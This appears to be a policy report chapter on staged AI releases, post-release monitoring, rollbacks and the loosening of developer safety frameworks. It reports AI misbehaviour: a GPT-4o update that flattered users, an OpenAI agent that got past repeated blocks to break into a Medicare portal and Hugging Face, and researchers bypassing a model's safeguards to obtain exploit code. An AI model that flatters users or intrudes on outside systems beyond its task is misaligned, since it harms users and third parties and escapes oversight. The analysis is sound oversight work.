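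Statisticians call this the rule of three, because after n sessions without an event, the upper limit is about 3/n.

| Sessions without harm | Highest rate still plausible | Events at that rate in 100 million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 300 |

The table assumes that the developer notices every harmful event. If its monitoring catches only a share s of them, the limit rises to 3/(n × s). If monitoring catches half, 10,000 sessions with no detected harm are compatible with up to 60,000 harmful events in 100 million sessions.

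A test that allows no harmful events during a stage will often fail a good model. This can happen, for example, when the developer wants to show with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful events is below 1 in 100,000, and the model's true rate is 1 in a million, a tenth of the limit.

| Harmful events allowed | Sessions needed | Chance that the good model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 74% |
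| 1 | 474,000 | 92% |
| 2 | 630,000 | 97% |

Allowing two events doesn't make the test easier for a bad model, because the extra sessions make up for it. A model with a true rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 has about a 5% chance of passing each row's test.

A usable exit test might read: "We will open the model to all paying customers once the final version has completed 630,000 sessions with no more than two confirmed cases of it helping someone break into a system without permission. If there is a third case, we will keep the current limits, fix the fault and restart the count." The developer would also need to say who confirms a case and how well its monitoring works.

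A limited release also has to measure the right thing. Before OpenAI released the update that made GPT-4o flatter people, it tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But the trial measured approval, which flattery tends to raise.

The same arithmetic is a strong argument for widening access gradually. After 10,000 clean sessions, jumping straight to 100 million could bring 30,000 harmful events. Expanding to 100,000 sessions instead could bring only about 30, given the same upper limit on the rate of harmful events. If that stage is also clean, the limit falls tenfold, so the next tenfold expansion again risks about 30. Four such steps reach 100 million sessions, and the developer can stop at any of them if harmful events appear.

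This reasoning fails for harms that are unacceptable even once. If a model could help someone cause an epidemic, developers cannot test for that risk by waiting to see whether it happens. For such risks, they have to rely on tests before release and on keeping the relevant abilities switched off.

### When a stage is poor evidence

The rule of three also assumes that early users resemble later ones, but developers usually choose early users because they differ. Suppose that one public session in 1,000 comes from someone with bad intentions, and that the model gives serious help in one in ten of those sessions. The overall rate is then 1 in 10,000, or 10,000 cases in 100 million sessions. A trial among vetted security companies includes no such people, so even a million sessions would not reveal the problem. A trial with 30,000 randomly chosen public sessions would have about a 95% chance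 of catching at least one case.

A developer therefore has to choose between limiting misuse and learning how the public will use the model. Trusted partners are unlikely to abuse it, but their good behaviour is weak evidence of how everyone else will behave. A random sample of the public gives a fair picture of ordinary use, but it also gives some dangerous people access. A sensible order is to start with trusted partners while people hired to attack the model look for weaknesses, and then to open a small, capped share of access to a random sample of the public.

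Having few customers is a further problem because sessions from the same customer aren't independent. If 20 customers run 500 sessions each, the developer has 10,000 sessions, but whether harm occurs may depend mostly on what each customer built. In that case the effective sample size is 20, and a clean record would still be compatible with harm from up to 14% of similar customers.

Some harms also take longer to appear than the stage lasts. A 30-day trial can reveal that a model writes insecure code, but not whether people who confide in the model every day are worse off after six months.

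A stage with four weeks of use, two weeks of analysis and two weeks of repairs takes eight weeks, about as long as the gap between recent Claude Opus versions, so the results would often arrive just as customers moved to the next version. Updates during the stage also make the results less useful. If a developer changes the model three times at regular intervals during a 10,000-session trial, the final version is used in only 2,500 sessions, and the highest plausible rate for that version is 12 in 10,000 instead of 3.

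Earlier results still have some value after a small update, because most of a model's behaviour usually stays the same. But the developer has to show that the relevant behaviour hasn't changed, which again raises the problem of detecting small changes.

Staging a small update adds little protection and delays fixes if the developer already tests its models well, monitors use and reliably blocks misuse. Staging matters more when pre-release tests are weak, or when a small gain could push a model past a dangerous level of capability. A reasonable compromise is to require a full staged release once the total gain since the last one is large. Minor updates could still go to a random 1% of traffic for a few days.

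### The argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its general approach iterative deployment. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that a gradual transition is better than a sudden one because it gives people, governments and institutions time to understand AI, adapt the economy and write rules. Society can also work out what it wants while the stakes are still fairly low, and developers can learn from real use and correct their mistakes before the next model.

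There is good evidence that opening access in stages reveals misuse that developers didn't anticipate. When OpenAI released GPT-3, it was very worried about organised disinformation, but the misuse it found included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies, neither of which had been among its top concerns. A company that had waited for a much stronger model before opening access would have discovered these misuses later and on a larger scale.

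OpenAI returned to the subject in March 2025 in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It wrote that it had once imagined human-level AI arriving at a single moment, and had thought the best preparation was to treat existing systems with far more caution than their apparent power justified, as it did with GPT-2. It now saw progress as continuous, so the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one.

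Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research before leaving in 2024, objected publicly. He wrote that the release had been fully consistent with iterative deployment, because OpenAI published the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, and that many security experts thanked it for its caution. The staged release did not depend on a belief in a sudden jump in capability. He also asked what evidence showed that the caution had been excessive given what people knew in 2019. His larger worry was that OpenAI was shifting the burden of proof, so that anyone who wanted to delay a release would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

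Brundage gives the better account of what OpenAI did, though the company deserves some allowance because in February 2019 it had announced only that it was withholding the full model and had no public timetable for the later sizes. His argument that the limited misuse of GPT-2 doesn't show the delay was a mistake is harder to answer. It shows that an immediate release would probably have gone well, but a precaution can be reasonable even if it proves unnecessary, as with insurance on a house that never burns down.

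Another objection is that society may not use the time that gradual release provides, since people can be exposed to a technology for years without adapting to it. OpenAI's attempts to detect machine-written text are an example. It built a detector for GPT-2, and in January 2023, after more than three years of experience with such models, it released a new one that recognised only 26% of machine-written text. It withdrew the tool six months later. The new detector had a much harder task, because it had to deal with many models instead of one, but society faces the same kind of difficulty in adapting to any technology that keeps improving.

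Cyber security shows the same gap between exposure and adaptation. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Clem Delangue, head of the AI platform Hugging Face, as saying that defences that stop one attack can stop millions more. His company used an open-weight model to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI replies that attackers adapt faster, because a hospital can't change its defences in a week the way a ransomware gang can change its tactics.

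Both men are probably right about the organisations they have in mind. A software company with a good security team can use two months of early access to find and repair flaws, but a hospital benefits only if its suppliers produce the repairs and somebody installs them. Project Glasswing could help by giving access to companies whose repairs reach many others. To judge whether it did, one would have to count the repairs that hospitals, water companies and other users had installed by the time comparable models became public. The number of flaws the partners found would be a much weaker measure.

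Altman's argument also depends on the stakes staying low, and OpenAI's own rating of Astra suggests that the stakes are no longer low for cyber attacks. Learning from mistakes works well while the mistakes do little harm. As models become more dangerous, developers have to do more of their learning through tests instead of public use.

### Should governments choose the customers?

The Sol release raised the question of who should decide when a stage ends and who gets access during it. The executive order provided for a review of models, but the administration took on the further power of approving OpenAI's customers one by one. Washenko (2026) commented "So much for voluntary review" in *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers*.

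There are good reasons for officials to be involved. A developer profits from a wider release, so it has an incentive to interpret its own test results favorably. Governments also know things that companies don't, such as which hostile groups are active and which undisclosed flaws exist in important systems. They can apply one standard to all developers, whereas a company that holds back alone may lose customers to a rival that doesn't.

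Critics objected to how the administration used this power. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained that appointees were deciding company by company who got the newest model, with "No law. No process. No oversight." OpenAI went along with the arrangement but said it shouldn't become the long-term default. A government that picks an AI company's customers can reward its friends and punish its critics, and that danger was hard to dismiss while Anthropic was suing over the Pentagon's decision to label it a national-security risk.

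The security expert Alex Stamos questioned the factual basis for the action against Fable 5. O'Brien reports that Stamos reviewed an analysis of research on the model by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, and found no risks beyond those in other publicly available models, including Chinese ones. Stamos's company sells AI security, so he isn't neutral, but his test is sensible, because restricting a model does little good if people can get the same help elsewhere.

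On 26 June, the government allowed a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies to use the stronger Mythos 5 again, while the supposedly safer Fable 5 stayed offline. This seemingly absurd decision makes some sense if officials were limiting who had access rather than which abilities were available, because a powerful model in the hands of 50 security teams may be less dangerous than a weaker one in the hands of millions of people. It makes less sense if Stamos is right that the weaker model added no new risk.

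Critics of Amodei's later proposals have raised a similar problem. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who says that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but never about controlling the officials who would hold the off switch. Le Pogam also fears that rules only large laboratories can afford to follow would protect them from competition. He has a point about the officials, though his company might benefit from lighter rules.

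A law could deal with much of this by requiring the government to publish its criteria for approving customers, decide within a fixed time, give reasons and allow an appeal. It could also let officials set conditions for a class of customers, such as operators of power grids, and leave the developer to check who qualifies. These rules wouldn't help with models outside the system. The Next Web reports that the US framework doesn't appear to cover open-weight models so far, and officials can't approve customers for those models because anyone can download them.

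## Monitoring after release and withdrawing a version

Some faults appear only once the public uses a model. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, although it had been through the company's usual tests. OpenAI later explained in unusual detail why it released the update anyway.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year in ChatGPT. For each update, OpenAI tests many small training changes separately and then combines them into one candidate. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April candidate combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data.

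In one of the changes, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Reward signals are scores that determine which answers training makes more likely. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from a few days earlier, had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called that post "relatively thin" and compared the later one to a good report on a service outage.

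OpenAI's automated tests of the combined model generally looked good, and so did the small trial with users. But the trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to get good ratings.

Some of the experts who try each model by hand said this one "felt" slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged flattery. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time but had no release test for it, and the tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. The company therefore had to weigh good quantitative results against the unease of a few testers, and it decided to release the model.

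OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already ruled out flattery, but the rule had no effect on this release because no test enforced it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday it could see a problem, and late that night it reduced the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

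The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI wrote that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a serious harm to one weekly user in 100,000 could have affected up to 5,000 people. A small trial would probably have missed a harm that rare.

OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". It promised that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a launch even if the evidence was hard to quantify and user trials looked good. It also added tests for flattery to its release process, said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

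These changes are sensible, though a new test for flattery mainly protects against a repeat of the same fault. The promise to act on testers' unease is more useful for faults that nobody has identified yet, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

### What to watch and who can see it

Five kinds of information are worth collecting after a release, and no single group has a good view of them all.

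| What to watch | Example | Who is best placed to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in behaviour | An assistant starts to flatter people | Users and business customers |
| Misuse | One account tries hundreds of ways around a safeguard | The developer |
| Incidents and near misses | An agent breaks into an outside website | The developer or the victim |
| New uses | People ask a general assistant for deeply personal advice | Customers, and the developer in part |
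| Outside tests | A researcher finds a way around a safeguard | Independent evaluators |

The example of personal advice comes from OpenAI, which wrote that it hadn't seen this use as much a year earlier.

Developers see the most of how a hosted model is used, because requests to it pass through their computers. They can't read every request, and doing so would invade their users' privacy. The European Commission's code of practice suggests methods that protect privacy, such as analysing data about requests instead of their full content. It also suggests anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find faults, and searches of public forums and known malware for signs of misuse.

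Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Access to the last lets evaluators see what the model could do if its safeguards failed. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days, or six weeks. But new Claude Opus versions have sometimes come out within six weeks of the previous one.

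Evaluators embedded in a company may be able to see far more than outsiders can, including internal models and the alarms that monitoring software raises. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. METR was already working inside Anthropic by then, but it was measuring how fast the company's models were improving rather than watching released products for faults.

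To monitor a model after release, an embedded evaluator would need standing access to incident records and the right to warn people outside the company. Without that right, the evaluator may learn of an incident early but have to wait for the company to disclose it.

Customers have the narrowest view but know their own use best. The healthcare start-up whose assistant changed after a supplier's update could have rerun a stored set of patient questions every day. It would probably have noticed the bad advice sooner, though only on the subjects those questions covered.

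### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked a public model's usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent found a way to make the Medicare statistics server carry out its instructions without a password.

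The agent read internal program files and settings and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, and the government rated the impact as low.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal (18 June in the United States) | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
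| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives the delay as 84 days, counted from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. OpenAI took up to eight weeks to find the breach and at least another four to report it. Services Australia then took five days to see the email, confirm the flaw and switch off the portal. The email had gone to a public inbox that staff checked once a day.

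OpenAI discovered GPT-4o's flattery within three days because millions of people could see it. But nobody outside the company used the OpenAI agent that entered a Medicare web portal. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the breach came to light through a review OpenAI began after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

That review covered billions of agent runs, which helps to explain the delay. If an automatic filter wrongly flags one run in 10,000, a billion runs produce 100,000 false alarms. A team of 20 people who each check 50 alarms a day would need 100 working days to check them all. The filter therefore has to look for something more specific. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal repeatedly blocked the agent before it found a way in, so a filter could search for repeated refusals followed by success.

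The size of the search doesn't explain why OpenAI took four weeks to send its email after recording the breach. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said it should have handled its response better.

On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models. It planned to disclose incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they needed minor investigation. Cases that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track", with an initial notice "as soon as possible", according to Tom's Hardware. Delaying publication in such cases is reasonable, because a description of a flaw can help attackers before the owner repairs it. But the owner needs a private warning as soon as possible, and a fixed deadline for that warning would have helped Services Australia.

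### Deadlines and powers in Europe

The European Commission code sets fixed reporting deadlines. Signatories must send an initial report to the AI Office, and to national authorities where applicable, if their model led to serious harm or they have good reason to suspect that it did.

| Result of the incident | Time allowed after the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
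| Serious cyber security breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The developer must then update the report at least every four weeks and send a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident.

Suppose the Medicare breach had happened in an EU country and officials had considered it serious, which is debatable given its low impact. The first report would have been due by 17 August, 24 days before OpenAI sent its email. The eight weeks before OpenAI knew of the breach wouldn't have counted toward the deadline, so a developer that rarely checks its records could meet every deadline and still leave victims uninformed for months.

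The duty to monitor is meant to prevent this, but the code defines post-market monitoring as starting when a model goes on the market, which excludes an internal agent. The separate duty to track serious incidents does cover a model's whole life. Developers must state in each incident report when the incident began, so officials can spot slow detection. The AI Office could use these dates to calculate how long each developer takes to discover its own incidents, and publish the averages.

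Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Using these powers requires enough staff. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They had seen employees rush from one urgent deadline to the next, while nobody was assigned to follow developments in frontier AI.

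### Telling customers what changed

OpenAI didn't announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had lacked detail. Outsiders had to work out what had changed. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted and compared the model's hidden instructions from before and after the rollback. OpenAI promised to announce future updates, even subtle ones, and to explain their known limitations.

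Business customers can protect themselves by pinning a version (requesting it by its dated label) and testing the next one before they switch. But pinning can also keep a known weakness in use, so the supplier must say when a new version contains an important safety fix, or a cautious customer may stay on the more dangerous version.

A dated label also doesn't cover everything that affects an answer. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, some requests about advanced AI development went to a less capable model without notice to the user. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed this, but in a 319-page system card. A user or an outside evaluator could have asked for Fable 5 by name, received a weaker model's answer and concluded that Fable 5 was bad at the task.

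Researchers objected to both the secrecy and the restriction. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that if Anthropic wanted to slow down AI that improves itself, it should stop using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else have it. Anthropic kept the restriction, citing its terms of service and the risk that foreign adversaries would use Claude to improve their chips. But within a day it agreed to show users when Fable 5 passed a request to Opus 4.8, and to give software customers a reason for each refusal. It also apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

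A notice with each affected answer is more useful than a changelog entry because customers can record which results to distrust. The notice can also help an attacker, who can reword a request after seeing that it triggered a safeguard. But the restriction mostly affected ordinary researchers, who need to know which model answered them, and a determined attacker could probably notice the drop in quality anyway.

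### Taking Claude Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either, as Fortune (2026) reported. The ban covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic employees.

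Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because the order took effect at once and the company couldn't reliably check users' nationalities. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the government hadn't ordered a general shutdown. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

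Officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tested other models and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration code, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the result matches what Stamos concluded.

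To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. On 26 June, when the government partly restored access to Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its work had "yielded significant progress", O'Brien reports. The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July after nearly three weeks offline. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce.

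Anthropic says the new classifier blocks Amazon's method over 99% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Suspending an account after ten blocked attempts would reduce that to just under 10%, though attackers can open new accounts. Anthropic adds that the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so customers got back a slightly less useful product under the same name.

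The episode showed that there was no agreed standard for when a bypass is serious enough to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack would still take, and how easily people can find the method. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon method would score low on added ability.

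Because a score alone doesn't determine the right response, developers could decide before release which findings call for a new filter, which for a rollback and which for a shutdown, and who can order each. Developers who follow the EU's code already have to list the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting a model's risks would no longer hold. Attaching a response to each condition would be a small addition.

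### Why going back gets harder

OpenAI could reverse the April 2025 update within a day because the new version had been in use for less than a week and the old one was still ready to run. Rollback gets harder as customers write instructions for the new version, test their products on it and rely on abilities the old one lacks. The developer may also have moved its computing power to newer models, and the old version may lack recent safety fixes.

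Users may also resist the withdrawal of a model they are attached to. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a companion. Within about a day, Altman said that paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back, and it stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026. OpenAI was replacing an old model with a newer one, but a developer that had to withdraw a popular model for safety reasons could face the same resistance.

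Suppose that each week, 5% of the customers who could still go back to the old version without extra work build something that needs the new one. A rollback would disrupt 5% of customers after one week, 34% after eight weeks and 74% after six months. At this assumed rate, if a fault takes 54 days to find, as the Medicare breach may have, a rollback would disrupt about a third of customers.

When updates are small, the developer loses little by reversing one and has fewer changes to check for the cause of a fault. Even so, OpenAI wasn't sure how much each part of its April update had contributed to the model's flattery. And if a fault entered eight updates ago, rolling back past it also removes the seven later updates, including their safety fixes. The developer will then usually prefer to repair the current version, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but an urgent repair leaves less time for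 testing.

A developer can keep rollback practical by having several older versions ready to run, including the last one that had a full risk assessment. It should also practise switching to them under real traffic. OpenAI's rollback took 24 hours partly because the company had to keep ChatGPT stable during the change. Customers can prepare by testing their products on a second model before they need it.

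### Weights that cannot be recalled

None of this works for a model that people have downloaded. The EU's code calls on developers to withdraw or recall a model if its risks become unacceptable, but anyone with a copy of the weights can keep using and sharing them. In a Marketing AI Institute article, Paul Roetzer said of the GPT-4o update, "If this was an open source model, you can't roll these things back." The developer can stop offering the files and publish a repaired version, but it can't make anyone switch, and people who want the faulty behavior have the least reason to do so.

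Monitoring is also weaker, because the developer can't see requests sent to copies that run on other people's computers. The developer has to rely on public reports, outside tests and traces of misuse, such as malware that someone wrote with the model.

The permanence of published weights can also protect customers. A supplier can't change the copy a hospital runs itself, and a foreign company can't lose its copy because of an American export order. If GPT-4o's weights had been published, its most attached users could have kept their version for as long as they had computers to run it. The code suggests that developers hold back the weights at first, which is a reasonable compromise because a few months on the developer's own servers can reveal faults while a rollback is still possible. The period has to be long enough to find problems that emerge slowly, since any fault discovered after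 publication will remain in some copies.

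## Keeping safety rules from loosening step by step

Developers revise their safety rules, sometimes more often than their models. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Anthropic issued five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. They came about four to six weeks apart, closer together than recent Claude Opus versions. If each revision relaxes a rule slightly, a model can pass every test in force on its release date even though the original rules would have held it back.

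METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 published frameworks in December 2025. All 12 provided for their own revision, but only eight set conditions for halting development.

### What developers changed and what they announced

Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, compared 12 pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven developers. Four pairs came from xAI, two each from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one each from OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean company Naver. The pairs include Anthropic's 2024 and 2026 rewrites and OpenAI's 2025 revision of its 2023 framework.

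The study tracks individual commitments, the statements in which a developer binds itself to a practice, whether with "must" or only with "may". For each commitment in the older version, Zhu recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document, and then looked for new commitments. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how strongly the wording binds them (for example, by replacing "will" with "may"), what they disclose, or what follows from a test result. Changes such as renumbering a section did not count.

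The next step was to check what a reader would learn from the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or announcement. A change is announced if the reader could tell its direction, partially announced if the account mentions the right area but omits the direction or substance, and silent if the account doesn't mention the change. For example, Microsoft partially announced a change to its framework reviews, which used to happen every six months and now happen at least every twelve. Its changelog mentioned only "adjusting the update cadence".

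| What the study counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed commitments that the developer weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | 230 of 306 | 75% |
| Material changes that were silent or only partially announced | 252 of 392 | 64% |
| Material changes that were silent | 118 of 392 | 30% |
| Weakenings that were silent or only partially announced | 130 of 187 | 70% |
| Strengthenings that were silent or only partially announced | 28 of 54 | 52% |

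Only the first row includes xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions.

The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If each of them counts as a strengthening, the share of weakenings falls to 48%. But a new commitment can be trivial, so neither percentage shows whether the frameworks as a whole became safer. The changes also varied by developer, as Anthropic's 2026 rewrite weakened, removed or moved 56 commitments, strengthened four and added 26, whereas Google DeepMind's 2026 revision strengthened ten, weakened six and added 11.

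Some individual changes are more revealing than the totals. Google DeepMind removed the example of a doubling in speed from its threshold for AI that accelerates AI research, while describing the thresholds as "sharpened" in its announcement. OpenAI dropped a promise to keep enabling outside research and government access, and did not list this among the 12 items in its changelog. In March 2025, Meta replaced its framework with a new file under the same version number. The new file no longer covered models that only match the best existing ones, an important exclusion when most releases improve on the last by a few points.

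The coding is the weak part of the study. A Claude model coded all 710 commitments first, and Zhu checked 244 of them individually. Three fresh runs of the model then produced some different codes, so Zhu re-examined 249 commitments. This reduced the share of changes coded as silent from 53% to 30%, but the share either silent or only partly announced fell only from 67% to 64%. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50, and their codes largely matched the study's on which changes were material and in which direction they went. Agreement on whether developers had announced the changes was about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. No second person coded anything, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, accounts for 165 of the 392 changes.

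The finding that most revised commitments became weaker is therefore firmer than the finding about silence. Developers left 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings out of their accounts completely, so the gap between the two comes mostly from vaguer descriptions of weakenings. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive. There is also no comparison with other industries, so it's unclear whether these rates are unusual.

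### Marginal risk as a ratchet

A framework can also loosen without any new wording if it measures a model against what rivals have already released. This measure, called marginal risk, is the risk that a release adds to what is already available. It is sensible for a single decision, and Alex Stamos applied it to Claude Fable 5, but each release becomes part of what is already available when the next developer decides.

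Suppose each developer may release a model that adds at most 10% to the existing risk, and five developers do so in turn.

| Release | Increase over the level just before it | Increase over the starting level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 21% |
| 3 | 10% | 33% |
| 4 | 10% | 46% |
| 5 | 10% | 61% |

If a rule allows each release to rise up to 10% above the previous one, five releases at that limit all pass, and the level ends 61% higher than it started (1.1⁵ = 1.61). After eight releases it has more than doubled. Halving the limit to 5% only delays the doubling to the fifteenth release. Under the 10% rule, a fixed ceiling of 50% above the starting level would have stopped the fifth release.

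The example assumes that every release adds risk. If a new model duplicates an old one, the people who would misuse it already have what they need, and total risk hardly rises. But nobody can measure a 10% difference in the risk of a catastrophe, and in practice the developer that wants to release the model decides whether it adds "little" risk.

Several current frameworks allow this kind of reasoning. Under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company "may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the rival's.

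The public acknowledgement rules out a silent change. The last two conditions are weaker because both are relative. If OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's block 80%, OpenAI could lower its rate to 90% and still be more protective than the rival. It would then let through ten times as many dangerous requests, and other developers could point to two weaker competitors instead of one.

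Zhu notes that Google DeepMind added a clause in 2025 that lets it consider marginal risk relative to competitors in its deployment decisions. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy works similarly, because each stronger open-weight release raises the threshold below which its standard procedures are enough.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) places more safeguards on the use of marginal risk arguments. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic must also assess the absolute risk from its models and acknowledge when that risk is significant, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. These requirements don't stop the rules from loosening step by step, but outsiders can compare each published assessment with the one from a year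 earlier.

### The pause pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes. The company then changed this commitment in stages.

In October 2024, Anthropic added to its policy that if the safeguards for a dangerous model weren't ready, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Its chief executive and another officer could approve the interim measures. Zhu calls this a silent weakening, because the changelog described the commitment as maintained. That is a little harsh, since the policy still required Anthropic to pause training in some cases where its security was inadequate.

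In May 2025, Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards. The same month, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that this level's security had to stop. Anthropic disclosed the change in its changelog, reasoning that theft by the few employees capable of it would not significantly affect the risks in question. That may be right, but Anthropic relaxed the standard just as it came into use.

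The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy removed the general pledge. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable models, and this promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when all competitors with such models have strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. It makes no such promise for a close race in which at least one competitor lacks strong safeguards. That is probably the normal case, since Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

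Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in the post announcing the change. Its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the end. American politics had shifted from safety towards competitiveness. One company might also be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone, since the research organisation RAND described the highest security level for model weights in its report as "currently not possible".

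The policy also argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member wrote that the company would no longer tie itself "to the mast".

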